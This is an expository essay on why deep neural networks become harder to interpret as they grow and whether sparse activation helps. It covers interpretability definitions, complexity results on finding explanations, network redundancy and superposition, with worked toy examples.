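# Why deep networks become harder to interpret as they grow, and sparse activation as a response

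## Representations, parameters and what it means to interpret them

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing it through a stack of layers. People write the training procedure, which then sets the numbers that the layers use in their calculations. Interpretability is the effort to find out what those numbers mean. A common complaint is that this gets harder as networks grow, because the most accurate networks tend to have the most numbers to explain. One proposed remedy is sparse activation, a design in which most of a network's units output zero on any given input, leaving fewer possible causes of each output to examine. Both the complaint and the remedy use terms that people often use loosely.

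### One input through one layer

In *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, Berzal (2026) writes the output of a layer as σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of input numbers, W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets called biases, and σ is the activation function. Each unit multiplies every input by its own weight for that input, adds up the products and its bias, and applies σ to the sum. A very common σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

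Take a layer with three inputs and four units, with weights invented for the example, and feed it two different inputs:

| Unit | Weights | Bias | Sum for (1, 0, 2) | Activation | Sum for (0, 1, 0) | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5, −1, 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1, 2, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

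The twelve weights and four biases are the layer's parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The activations are the values the units take on a given input, so they vary with the input. They are (1.5, 0, 0, 1) for the first input and (0, 2, 1.5, 1) for the second. This list of activations is the layer's representation of the input, and it is all the next layer receives.

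The L0 of a list is the number of non-zero entries in it. The first representation has an L0 of 2 and the second has an L0 of 3. L0 also applies to parameters, and the twelve weights in the table have an L0 of 10. A layer is sparsely activated when the L0 of its activations is small compared with the number of its units, regardless of the L0 of its weights.

The parameters describe a network completely, but understanding them requires knowing what the activations represent. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the parameters to a compiled program and the activations to its variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables stand for. Similarly, the weight of −1 between the second input and unit 1 is meaningless until one knows what that input and unit represent. Elhage and colleagues add that a network has many more parameters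 than activations, which makes the activations more likely to be the key to understanding it. The image classifier in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), for example, had 60 million parameters and 650,000 neurons, or about 92 parameters per neuron.

A neuron here means one coordinate of a layer on which an activation function acts, like each of the four units in the table. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "this is a dog" or "this word is a surname". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for calling something in the activations a feature: it has to predict when the concept is present, and changing it has to change the network's behaviour accordingly. A feature is often a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture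 of many neurons. Some neurons carry exactly one feature, but Elhage and colleagues also describe one that responds to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic.

### Why networks learn their own representations

Before deep learning became dominant, engineers mostly designed features by hand. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) wrote in *Representation Learning* that much of the effort of deploying machine learning went into this work. They thought this showed a weakness in the algorithms, which could not extract the useful information from raw data themselves. Hand-designed features had the advantage that their designers knew what each one meant.

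Learned representations were more accurate than the older methods. Bengio and colleagues list a speech benchmark on which a learned representation cut the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%, with the same amount of training data as the older method. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier of Krizhevsky and colleagues lowered the best error rate from 26.1% to 15.3%.

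Such networks can be called powerful because of the low error just described or because of their expressive power, which is the range of functions they could compute with suitable parameters. As Berzal recounts, George Cybenko proved that a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer has enough neurons. Andrew Barron later showed how many neurons are enough for one class of functions. His upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons, so halving the bound takes four times as many neurons.

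Depth adds expressive power faster than width does. A ReLU network computes a single linear formula as long as the same neurons stay at zero, and the formula changes when a change in the input switches a neuron on or off. This divides the possible inputs into regions, each with its own formula, and the number of regions is a measure of how intricate a function the network can compute. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves a lower bound on the maximum number of regions. The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. For a network with two inputs, it is 151,552 regions with four layers of eight neurons and 529 with the same 32 neurons in a single layer.

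These figures are for the best possible setting of the parameters, though, which training may not find. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), before training, the average number of regions that a straight line through the input space crosses grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The paper's theory and experiments suggest that trained networks also stay far below the exponential maximum. So a large network probably computes something much simpler than it could, which may make it a little easier to explain.

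Bengio and colleagues instead count the regions of input a model can tell apart with a given number of parameters, which bears more directly on interpretation. A decision tree or a clustering method needs roughly N parameters to distinguish N regions, because each region has its own parameters. A multi-layer network with about N parameters can distinguish up to 2^k regions, where k is the number of non-zero activations, because it uses the same weight for many inputs that have little in common. This reuse is efficient, but it means one can't identify which cases a given weight is for, as one can with a branch of a tree.

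The k in that formula is the L0 of the representation, so by this measure a sparser network is less expressive. The loss may be smaller than it appears, because the formula leaves out the choice of which neurons are active, which also carries information. If exactly five of 100 neurons are active, the formula gives 2^5 = 32, but there are about 75 million ways to choose the five.

### What "interpretable" can mean

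Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the word, and meant different things by it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study, still sorts its models by the distinctions Lipton drew.

The strictest sense is simulatability, which requires that a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The four-neuron layer above meets this standard easily, but the classifier of Krizhevsky and colleagues does not. Just reading its parameters aloud at one per second would take 694 days without a break. People may disagree about what counts as reasonable, but Lipton points out that human capacity is so limited that their answers can only differ by a few orders of magnitude. Simulatability depends on a model's size rather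 than its kind, so a linear model with a huge number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Lipton also notes that size could mean the whole model or only the computation behind one prediction. A decision tree may have thousands of nodes while any single case passes through a dozen. Sparse activation is meant to reduce the second kind of size. A neuron at zero contributes nothing to the sums in the next layer, so if the next layer also had four neurons, only 8 of its 16 weights would matter for the first input in the table. The parameter count doesn't change, and someone simulating the network by hand would still have to work out which neurons are at zero. In principle, simulatability is simple to test by giving people inputs and checking whether they can reproduce the outputs within a reasonable error and time. *Learning a Formula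 of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did this in a survey, using multiple-choice questions about the output of a formula.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might represent all patients with blood pressure above some value. A decomposable model doesn't have to be small. The toy layer is simulatable but not decomposable, because a reader can compute the activation of neuron 3 but can't say what it represents.

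Lipton advises caution even where the parts seem to have obvious meanings. For example, a linear model that predicts flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the inputs also include old age or a weak immune system. There is no standard test of interpretability. The 2020 survey asked people how a formula's behaviour would change if one variable moved within a given interval. A narrower measure, per-unit interpretability, is more practical for large networks. It is how well a short description of a single unit predicts when that unit is active.

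Lipton has another category, for the training algorithm, which covers, for instance, whether one can prove that training will reach a unique solution. This is possible for linear models but generally not for deep networks. Arguments about model size seldom depend on this category.

Post-hoc explanation leaves the model as opaque as before and tries to account for individual outputs afterwards, for example by highlighting the pixels that most influenced a classification or by showing similar cases from the training data. This does not reduce the model's accuracy, but Lipton warns that the explanations can be plausible and wrong, as when people explain a biased admissions decision by citing the candidate's "leadership". *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this weakness arises because most such methods work on an approximation of the model and not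 on its own computation.

Researchers test post-hoc explanations by checking either how well they reflect the model's actual decision process or whether they help someone predict its outputs on new inputs. The second test is also called simulatability, for example in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). It differs from Lipton's simulatability, which starts from the model's parameters, because it gives someone an explanation and requires only a good guess at the output.

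The results so far are modest. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes tests of five explanation methods on human subjects, with clear gains in only two cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. Language models can replace the human subjects at lower cost, but in tests by Poché and colleagues they were mostly solving the task themselves. They could score above 0.7 on several datasets with no explanation, while always giving the correct label would have scored 0.5 because the model under study was wrong on half the test cases.

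### The claim

*Sparsely Activated Networks* (Bizopoulos and Koutsouris, 2019) argues that as deep networks became more accurate, the description of what they had learned grew longer. Its length grows with the number of weights and the number of non-zero activations. The paper treats a network with more of either as more complex, and so harder to use in fields like healthcare, where people want to know why a model gives its answer and need to trace an output to "a specific set of neurons".

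Bizopoulos's doctoral thesis, which has the same title as the paper *Sparsely Activated Networks* (Bizopoulos, 2019), says more bluntly that deep learning has sacrificed interpretable representations for its success, since these consist of millions of parameters. Strictly speaking, a representation consists of activations, which the parameters produce. The looser wording makes some sense for the networks in the thesis, which compress a signal into a few weights and a few activations that together represent it, but it conflates the number of parameters with the number of activations. A network can have a great many weights and very few active neurons.

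Bizopoulos and Koutsouris use the claim to motivate their design but give no measurements to support it. The claim also mixes two of Lipton's senses of interpretability. Tracing an output to particular neurons is useful mainly if those neurons have clear meanings, which is decomposability. But they cite the network's size as the reason, which bears on simulatability and doesn't determine whether the network's parts have clear meanings.

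The worry is still current. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and how well people understand how they do it, and they expect it may widen as models grow. But their survey also cites recent work on transformers, the design behind today's language models, in which spreading activations over a much wider layer made representations easier to interpret, even though it added neurons and weights.

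The first question is whether networks become harder to interpret as their weights and active neurons multiply, and in what sense of "interpret". If they do, the cause could be the number of weights and active neurons itself, or it could be superposition, in which networks may store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. A further question is whether forcing most activations to zero would make the remaining ones easier to understand or would only reduce their number.

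## Why more parameters make a longer explanation

The claim that larger networks are harder to interpret rests mostly on counting. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A full account of a network has to mention every part that affects what the network does.
2. The number of such parts grows with the number of parameters.
3. The amount a person can remember, and the time they have for reading, do not grow.
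4. So beyond some size, nobody can hold a full account of a network in mind.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is small by today's standards. It represents each word or word fragment as a list of 768 numbers. Each of its 12 layers contains a feedforward block, which uses one table of weights to expand the list to 3,072 neurons and another to shrink it back to 768 numbers. Together the two tables hold 2 × 768 × 3,072 weights, or about 4.7 million. Someone reading one weight per second, day and night, would need about 55 days to read a single block and almost four years to read all 124 million parameters.

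### Experiments on people

Experiments on human readers have to use much smaller models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to predict New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. They varied whether the model used two properties of an apartment or eight, and whether participants could see its weights or only its predictions. After rounding, the two models gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and the four experiments together had 3,800.

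The smaller model is easy to work out by hand. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000, so an apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet comes to $1,516,000. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the three parameters of the two-input model guessed much better than the other groups. Those who could see the nine parameters of the eight-input model did worse than people who saw no parameters at all. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but a second experiment with 750 new participants gave the same result.

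Being able to simulate the model did not bring the other benefits people expect from interpretability. Participants who saw the small model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who had the large model with hidden weights, although following either model would have made them more accurate. Both models overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because they added so much for each extra bathroom, and participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In their last experiment, a message pointing out the combination eliminated the difference. These experiments tested laypeople on one task with one kind of linear model.

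Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the length of explanations. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. The explanations were sets of if-then rules about the food preferences or medicines of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In the experiment on length, each set had two, five or ten lines. Each additional line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, though this effect passed the study's strict significance test for only one of the two topics. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds.

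Neither kind of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. A similar experiment, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found a slight downward trend in accuracy as explanations got longer.

These results fit the premise that human capacity is limited, but over the range tested, each extra line added a steady one second, and there was no point at which understanding collapsed. One second per line is also the reading speed assumed for GPT-2 above. That added time is negligible for ten lines but makes reading 4.7 million impractical.

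### Complexity that does not depend on the parameter count

The number of parameters is a crude measure of how much there is to explain. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The counting argument uses the first, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider unreliable because a very complicated thing and a very simple one both count as one. Stronger versions of the argument use the length of the shortest possible description.

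Lillicrap and Kording (2019) illustrate this with two games in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. Any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better, and a network that plays Go well has to store this information. On this view, the explanation of such a network is long because the game is complicated, and a designer couldn't shorten it much by choosing a smaller network.

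Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising objects depends on many facts that can't be derived from general principles. Adults know, for instance, what materials balloons are made of and that clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording report that the compression methods available in 2019 could not readily reduce networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters. Reading that many at one per second would take 28 hours, compared with 694 days for the classifier of Krizhevsky and colleagues. But they stress that people can't understand the compressed networks either, so reading time is not the only obstacle. They advise studying how networks learn, because the code that defines and trains a network can be under 100 lines long. They leave open the possibility that someone will eventually find a good language for describing trained networks.

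Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation simpler than the model it explains must disagree with the model on at least one input. Rao treats an explanation as a function that predicts the model's output for every input, and measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. If the explanation and the model agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's shorter program would also compute the model. This contradicts the assumption that the model's shortest program is longer.

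This theorem holds regardless of how many parameters the network has. By itself, it doesn't establish how often the explanation is wrong, or how badly. Rao also assumes that the length of the shortest program corresponds to the mental effort of understanding, which seems doubtful because a few lines of code can produce behaviour that nobody can follow. The shortest program for a trained network might even consist largely of its training code and data, which would reveal little about how the network works.

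Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to the task. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is:

length of explanation + average log-perplexity ≥ average C(Y | X)

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the right output, and C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output Y from the input X. The inequality applies only to completely faithful explanations, from which a fixed program could compute the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. If the right outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, such an explanation has to be long, but a person can only understand an explanation that is reasonably short.

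However, the inequality is weak when the output is short. C(Y | X) can't be much larger than the length of the output, since a program can always spell the output out. An image classifier that names one of 1,000 categories outputs about ten bits, so the inequality requires only a very short explanation. It can require a longer one for models that write long texts or generate images.

### How hard explanations are to find

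Even if a short explanation exists, someone has to find it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of models by how quickly the work of answering questions about them grows with their size. The models it covers have only yes-or-no inputs and outputs. One question is which smallest set of inputs guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are. In the paper's example, a journal's system rejects an article because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and nothing else about the article could have changed that.

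| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | One-layer linear model | Multi-layer network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
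| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams generalise decision trees. "Polynomial" means that the time needed to answer a question grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which is usually manageable. For the other classes in the table, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most experts believe none exists. For example, checking by brute force whether 50 out of 100 inputs guarantee a decision would require trying all 2⁵⁰ settings of the other 50, or about a million billion. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably even harder than NP-complete ones.

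The table mostly supports the view that neural networks are the hardest of the three to explain, but it does not give a simple ranking, because one question is hard for decision trees and a different one is hard for linear models. Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow with deep networks. The questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. A finer analysis shows that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six, if the weights have limited precision and a widely held assumption in complexity theory is true.

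In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits, small sets of neurons that carry out a particular behaviour. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose ten neurons from one of GPT-2 small's 3,072-neuron layers, which is too many to try them all. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete, and that finding one that does so on every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The search remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest.

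Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier but still useful task. An efficient method can find a circuit that reproduces the network's output on a given input and identify at least one neuron the circuit needs, although other neurons may be unnecessary. They think that a popular automated method, which removes parts of a network one at a time as long as the behaviour hardly changes, solves this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits such methods find often contain unnecessary parts or stop matching the network on new inputs.

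All these proofs concern the worst case. If the usual assumptions hold, they rule out an efficient method that works for every network, but they do not show that any particular trained network cannot be explained. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes them easier to explain, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also suggest translating some circuit searches into a form that programs for solving NP-complete problems can handle, since such programs often work well in practice.

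Considering only realistic inputs may not make the worst case easier. *Hard to Explain* (2024) analyses what happens when a second model decides which inputs count as realistic. If that model is a multi-layer network, questions about a decision diagram become as hard as questions about a multi-layer network.

### Trained networks are redundant

The weakest premise of the counting argument is that the number of parts that matter grows with the number of parameters. Bizopoulos and Koutsouris hold that size makes networks hard to interpret, but they also cite research on how redundant the weights are. Researchers can often prune (delete) a large share of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller one that could have reached the same accuracy if trained alone. Bizopoulos and Koutsouris state that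 every deep network contains a subnetwork as accurate as the whole, but experiments on particular networks cannot establish that this is true of all of them.

Research has found that networks can easily learn random labels. Suppose one network memorises random labels for thousands of photographs, while an identical one learns the correct labels. An explanation of the first can hardly be shorter than the list of labels. The second may have learned regularities that allow a shorter explanation, even though it has the same number of parameters.

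A network's complexity can also change during training while its number of parameters stays the same. This happens in "grokking", where a network seems only to memorise its training data for a long time and then abruptly starts to do well on new data. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network's internal complexity, as measured by minimum description length for example, typically falls at this point.

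*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives an extreme example, a simulated network of 5,000 units. The network has room for 25 million connections, but its activity stays within a six-dimensional space, so six numbers are enough to describe its state at any moment. The example is limited evidence about deep learning, because the network is linear and its pattern of connections forces the activity to be simple.

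So the parameter count is a poor measure of how long an explanation has to be, and premise 2 is false as stated. A weaker conclusion can still hold, that the length depends on what is left after the redundancy is removed. For networks trained on ImageNet, the roughly 100,000 parameters that Lillicrap and Kording mention are far more than anyone can hold in mind. Better compression methods could lower that number, but harder tasks would probably raise it.

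Redundancy can also make a network harder to investigate. If two circuits do the same job, removing one may not change the output, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is coNP-complete to check whether an output stays the same no matter which neurons, up to a given number, are removed from a chosen set. The check is feasible when the set is small.

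### Partial accounts, machine readers and hierarchies

People often want less than the full account that Premise 1 assumes they want. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up on complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Rao proves that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs.

Sparse activation is attractive because it leaves fewer weights to explain for each input. If only 31 of the 3,072 neurons (1%) in a feedforward block the size of GPT-2 small's are active on some input, only 31 × 768 = 23,808 weights in the second table affect the block's output. Reading them at one per second takes under seven hours, and a computer can work out almost instantly which 31 neurons are active.

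This is a good reply when someone wants to know why a model gave a particular answer. It is less convincing when they want to know whether the model will ever do something dangerous, because that behaviour may occur only on inputs nobody has examined. Adolfi and colleagues discuss "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified account matches the network on the inputs used to test it but fails on others.

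Another reply is that machines can do the reading, which avoids the limits on human time and memory in premise 3. Lillicrap and Kording mention that future AI systems may understand networks that people cannot. Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability among six current research orientations and discuss guardrails for it. A computer can easily read 4.7 million weights. But a machine must still explain the network to people, and if its account is simpler than the network in Rao's sense, it will be wrong somewhere. The proofs about how hard explanations are to find also apply to machines as much as to people. People would therefore still have to decide how far to trust a summary that they cannot check in full.

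The last reply, also to premise 3, is that a good explanation can be hierarchical. Lage and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's argument that people can keep about seven items in working memory. But an item can be a group of things. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember one by one but easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. In the same way, someone might understand a network as a few large components, each made of smaller ones, without thinking about all the weights at once.

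The experiment by Lage and colleagues gives this idea only limited support. Participants took about 8 seconds longer in the food version and 13 seconds longer in the medicine version when a recurring combination of conditions had its own name than when the rules spelled it out each time. But each named concept appeared only twice in a rule set, so participants had little opportunity to benefit from learning it. A concept that came up thousands of times in a network might well be worth the initial effort.

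Whether such concepts exist depends on how the network works. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anything similar will work for brains performing complicated tasks, because each cell may be unique. An artificial network would be easiest to describe as a hierarchy of components if each neuron had one job, because neurons with related jobs could then form a group. The neuron that responds to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars would have to belong to at least two groups.

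## How a network stores more features than it has neurons

The neuron that responds to both cats and cars is in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In*, an essay on the network's circuits, argues that the neuron is not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Artificial images designed to excite it contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, with no sign of a common property.

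Neurons with several meanings make weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them adds only one parameter, but it stands for 25 connections between meanings that nobody can consider separately.

In language models, few neurons seem to have a single meaning. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an online essay, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, fewer than 2%, accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation. Some of the other neurons may also have a single meaning that GPT-4 missed.

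### Overlapping directions

*Zoom In* also describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no car neuron, because the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. So the network mixes cars with dogs after it had already separated them.

The essay calls storing more features than neurons superposition, and suggests that it saves neurons. In a layer with m dimensions (numbers in its list of activations), at most m directions can be at right angles to each other. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. If each feature uses one of these directions, a layer can hold many more features than it has dimensions. The drawback is interference, where reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction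 overlaps with it.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, despite the interference between them, under three conditions. There must be more useful features than dimensions, each feature must be rare, and a non-linearity such as ReLU must filter out small interference. Language seems to meet the first two conditions easily. For example, a model may store facts about a minor public figure whose name makes up less than one in a million words of its training text.

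The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two features that share one dimension to show the role of the non-linearity. The first feature adds 1 to a number h when present, and the second subtracts 1. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are present, when they cancel out and both readings are 0. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present on only 0.25%. The readings then leave about 5% of each feature's variance unexplained, and this share shrinks as the features become rarer. Without the ReLU, the best linear reading leaves half the variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

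### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the hypothesis on small networks with artificial data, so that they knew exactly what the features were. Their basic network computes

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is a list of n feature values. The weights W compress it into a shorter list of m numbers, and the same weights, transposed (Wᵀ), expand it back to n. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Training adjusts W and the biases b to make the output match the input as closely as possible, and errors on important features count for more. Elhage and colleagues varied n, m, and how rare and how important the features were.

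In one experiment, a network compressed 20 features into five dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network stored only the five most important ones, at right angles to each other. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them. At first it paired less important features in opposite directions, as in the example with h, and later used more complicated arrangements. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more than five features.

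The changes were often abrupt. For example, networks used half a dimension per feature across a wide range of feature rarity, because they arranged all their features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. The Redwood group also found that the outcome depended strongly on the activation function.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies a related model with a quadratic loss. In that model, the most important features can each get their own dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions. Features share dimensions only if their values have heavy tails, as they do when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large.

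### Five features in two dimensions

In one example, a network represents five equally important features, A to E, each with the value 0 or 1. Their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbouring directions are 72° apart and non-neighbouring ones are 144° apart. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in networks trained on features that were each present 5% of the time.

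For two features, the entry in WᵀW is the squared length of the directions times the cosine of the angle between them. Let the squared length be 1.447 and the bias −0.447, and suppose only A is active:

- A is read as 1.447 − 0.447 = 1.
- B and E, at 72°, are read as 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0.
- C and D, at 144°, come to 1.447 × (−0.809) − 0.447 = −1.618, which the ReLU turns into 0.

Two dimensions are therefore enough to read any one of the five features perfectly. Problems arise when several are active together:

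| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When neighbouring features A and B are active together, they reinforce each other, so the network reads both too strongly. The error is much worse when A and C are active together, because each pushes the other's reading below zero. The network then misses both and reports B, which is absent. When all five features are active together, their directions cancel out.

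The pentagon works better when features are rare, because they seldom coincide. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only 2.3% of inputs, and the pentagon's squared error, summed over the five features, averages 0.03. A network that stored A and B perfectly and always guessed the average value for the other three would have an error of 0.14. If each feature is present half the time, two or more coincide on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon's error rises to 1.51, compared with 0.75 for the other network. Both networks have ten weights and five biases, so they can't be distinguished by parameter count.

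The pentagon also shows how superposition makes weights misleading. The entry of 0.447 between A and B in WᵀW is only a by-product of storing five features in two dimensions, but it can be mistaken for evidence that A promotes B. Olah, Turner and Conerly consider such weights a central problem for explaining a model's behaviour in general (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025). For a single input, one can largely avoid the problem by looking only at what is active.

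### From dimensions to neurons

No activation function acts on the compressed list in this model, so the list's dimensions are not strictly neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a hidden layer of 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features.

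The networks all had about 8,000 weights and differed only in how often the features were present. When the features were always present, each neuron represented a single feature. When each feature was present 10% of the time, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic.

Many of the polysemantic neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its main feature, so a researcher who looks only at those activations will think the neuron has a single meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that real language models have many such neurons.

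### Why a larger network need not escape

A larger network has more dimensions, but it can also find more features worth storing, so it may still not give each feature its own dimension. In the toy model, when there were far more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. A language model could behave similarly as long as there are still rarer names, facts and phrases that slightly improve its predictions. If the model ran out of useful features to add, superposition should fade. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear with scale, stay constant or increase.

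Adding neurons can reduce polysemanticity even when the number of non-zero weights stays the same. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Kong and others kept that number fixed while splitting neurons into several, each with fewer connections. On small logic tasks, measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how superposition affects a network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They used nearly the same toy model, with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They controlled superposition by changing the weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls weights towards zero.

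With strong weight decay, the networks stored few features beyond the most common ones, and the loss depended on how common the ignored features were. With weight decay reversed, so that it pushed every feature's vector towards a length of 1, the networks stored nearly all the features with some overlap. The loss was inversely proportional to the width m (the number of dimensions) for a wide range of feature frequencies.

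When many directions spread out evenly in m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them averages about 1/m. The loss from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width m halves the loss. If the feature frequencies are very uneven, the loss follows a different rule. When the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α and α is above 1.5, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(2(α − 1)). Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not prove it.

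They then tested the law on four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or word fragment) as a feature, with its row of weights in the model's output layer as its direction. The average squared overlap between these rows was roughly proportional to 1/m. To the losses they fitted the formula

loss = C/m^k + constant

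where the constant covers whatever doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of text. The best fit was k = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. At that value, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on size.

This evidence is suggestive but doesn't show that superposition causes the scaling. The overlaps come only from the output layer, where more than 50,000 tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. Tokens also aren't the abstract features interpretability researchers usually look for. The wider models were deeper too, so Liu and colleagues can't separate the effects of width and depth. They also cite an earlier theory in which the same 1/m law comes from averaging out noise, although they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

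If Liu and colleagues are right, features in a wider network interfere with each other less but still share neurons. The typical overlap between two features, 1/√m for a network of width m, would be 0.036 at GPT-2 small's width of 768 and 0.011 at a width of 8,192. In the toy model, networks with stronger superposition also had lower loss than others of the same width. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend training methods that encourage superposition, although this would make individual neurons harder to interpret.

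### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

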